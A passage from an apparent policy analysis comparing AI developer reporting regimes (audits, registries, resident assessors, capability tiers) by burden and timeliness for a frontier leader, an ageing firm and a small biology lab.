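| Yearly outside audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | More than a year | The lab; single omissions |
| Resident assessors | No fixed number | None, as it has no assessors | None, as it has no assessors | Days at best, but no legal limit | Both smaller companies; anything outside the agreed scope |

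The number of filings is a poor guide to the burden. The registry requires more filings from the leader than any other design does, yet it might take less of the leader's time than one full report. The ageing firm files four times a year under either the ordinary quarterly schedule or the changes-only version, but the changes-only version could take an eighth as much work.

The choice of schedule matters a good deal for the leader. It discovers new things all year, so few of its quarterly reports would be empty, and a yearly report could arrive after it had replaced the model described. The registry would not reveal the leader's most important discovery until the leader decided to release the model. Resident assessors could reveal it within days, and the leader is the only one of the three that could sensibly host them.

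The critics' complaint about fixed reports fits the ageing firm almost perfectly. Its fourth report would be nearly identical to its first, and an official would learn as much from one line confirming that nothing significant had changed. A purely triggered system would require no reports from the firm, which would be even less work. But nobody would have to check whether customers had found a dangerous new use for the model, and the firm might have let its safety staff go when it stopped developing new models.

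Changing how often developers report has no effect on a developer outside the rules, such as the biology lab. Five of the designs don't cover the lab, and resident assessors would be far too expensive. Capability tiers would cover it, but tests and documents would cost more than 4% of its revenue, based on The Future Society's estimate for a general-purpose model of this size. The registry would cost it much less. An official who read in the lab's entry that it had trained a model on viruses that infect humans could ask for more information, without making every other small lab write a report.
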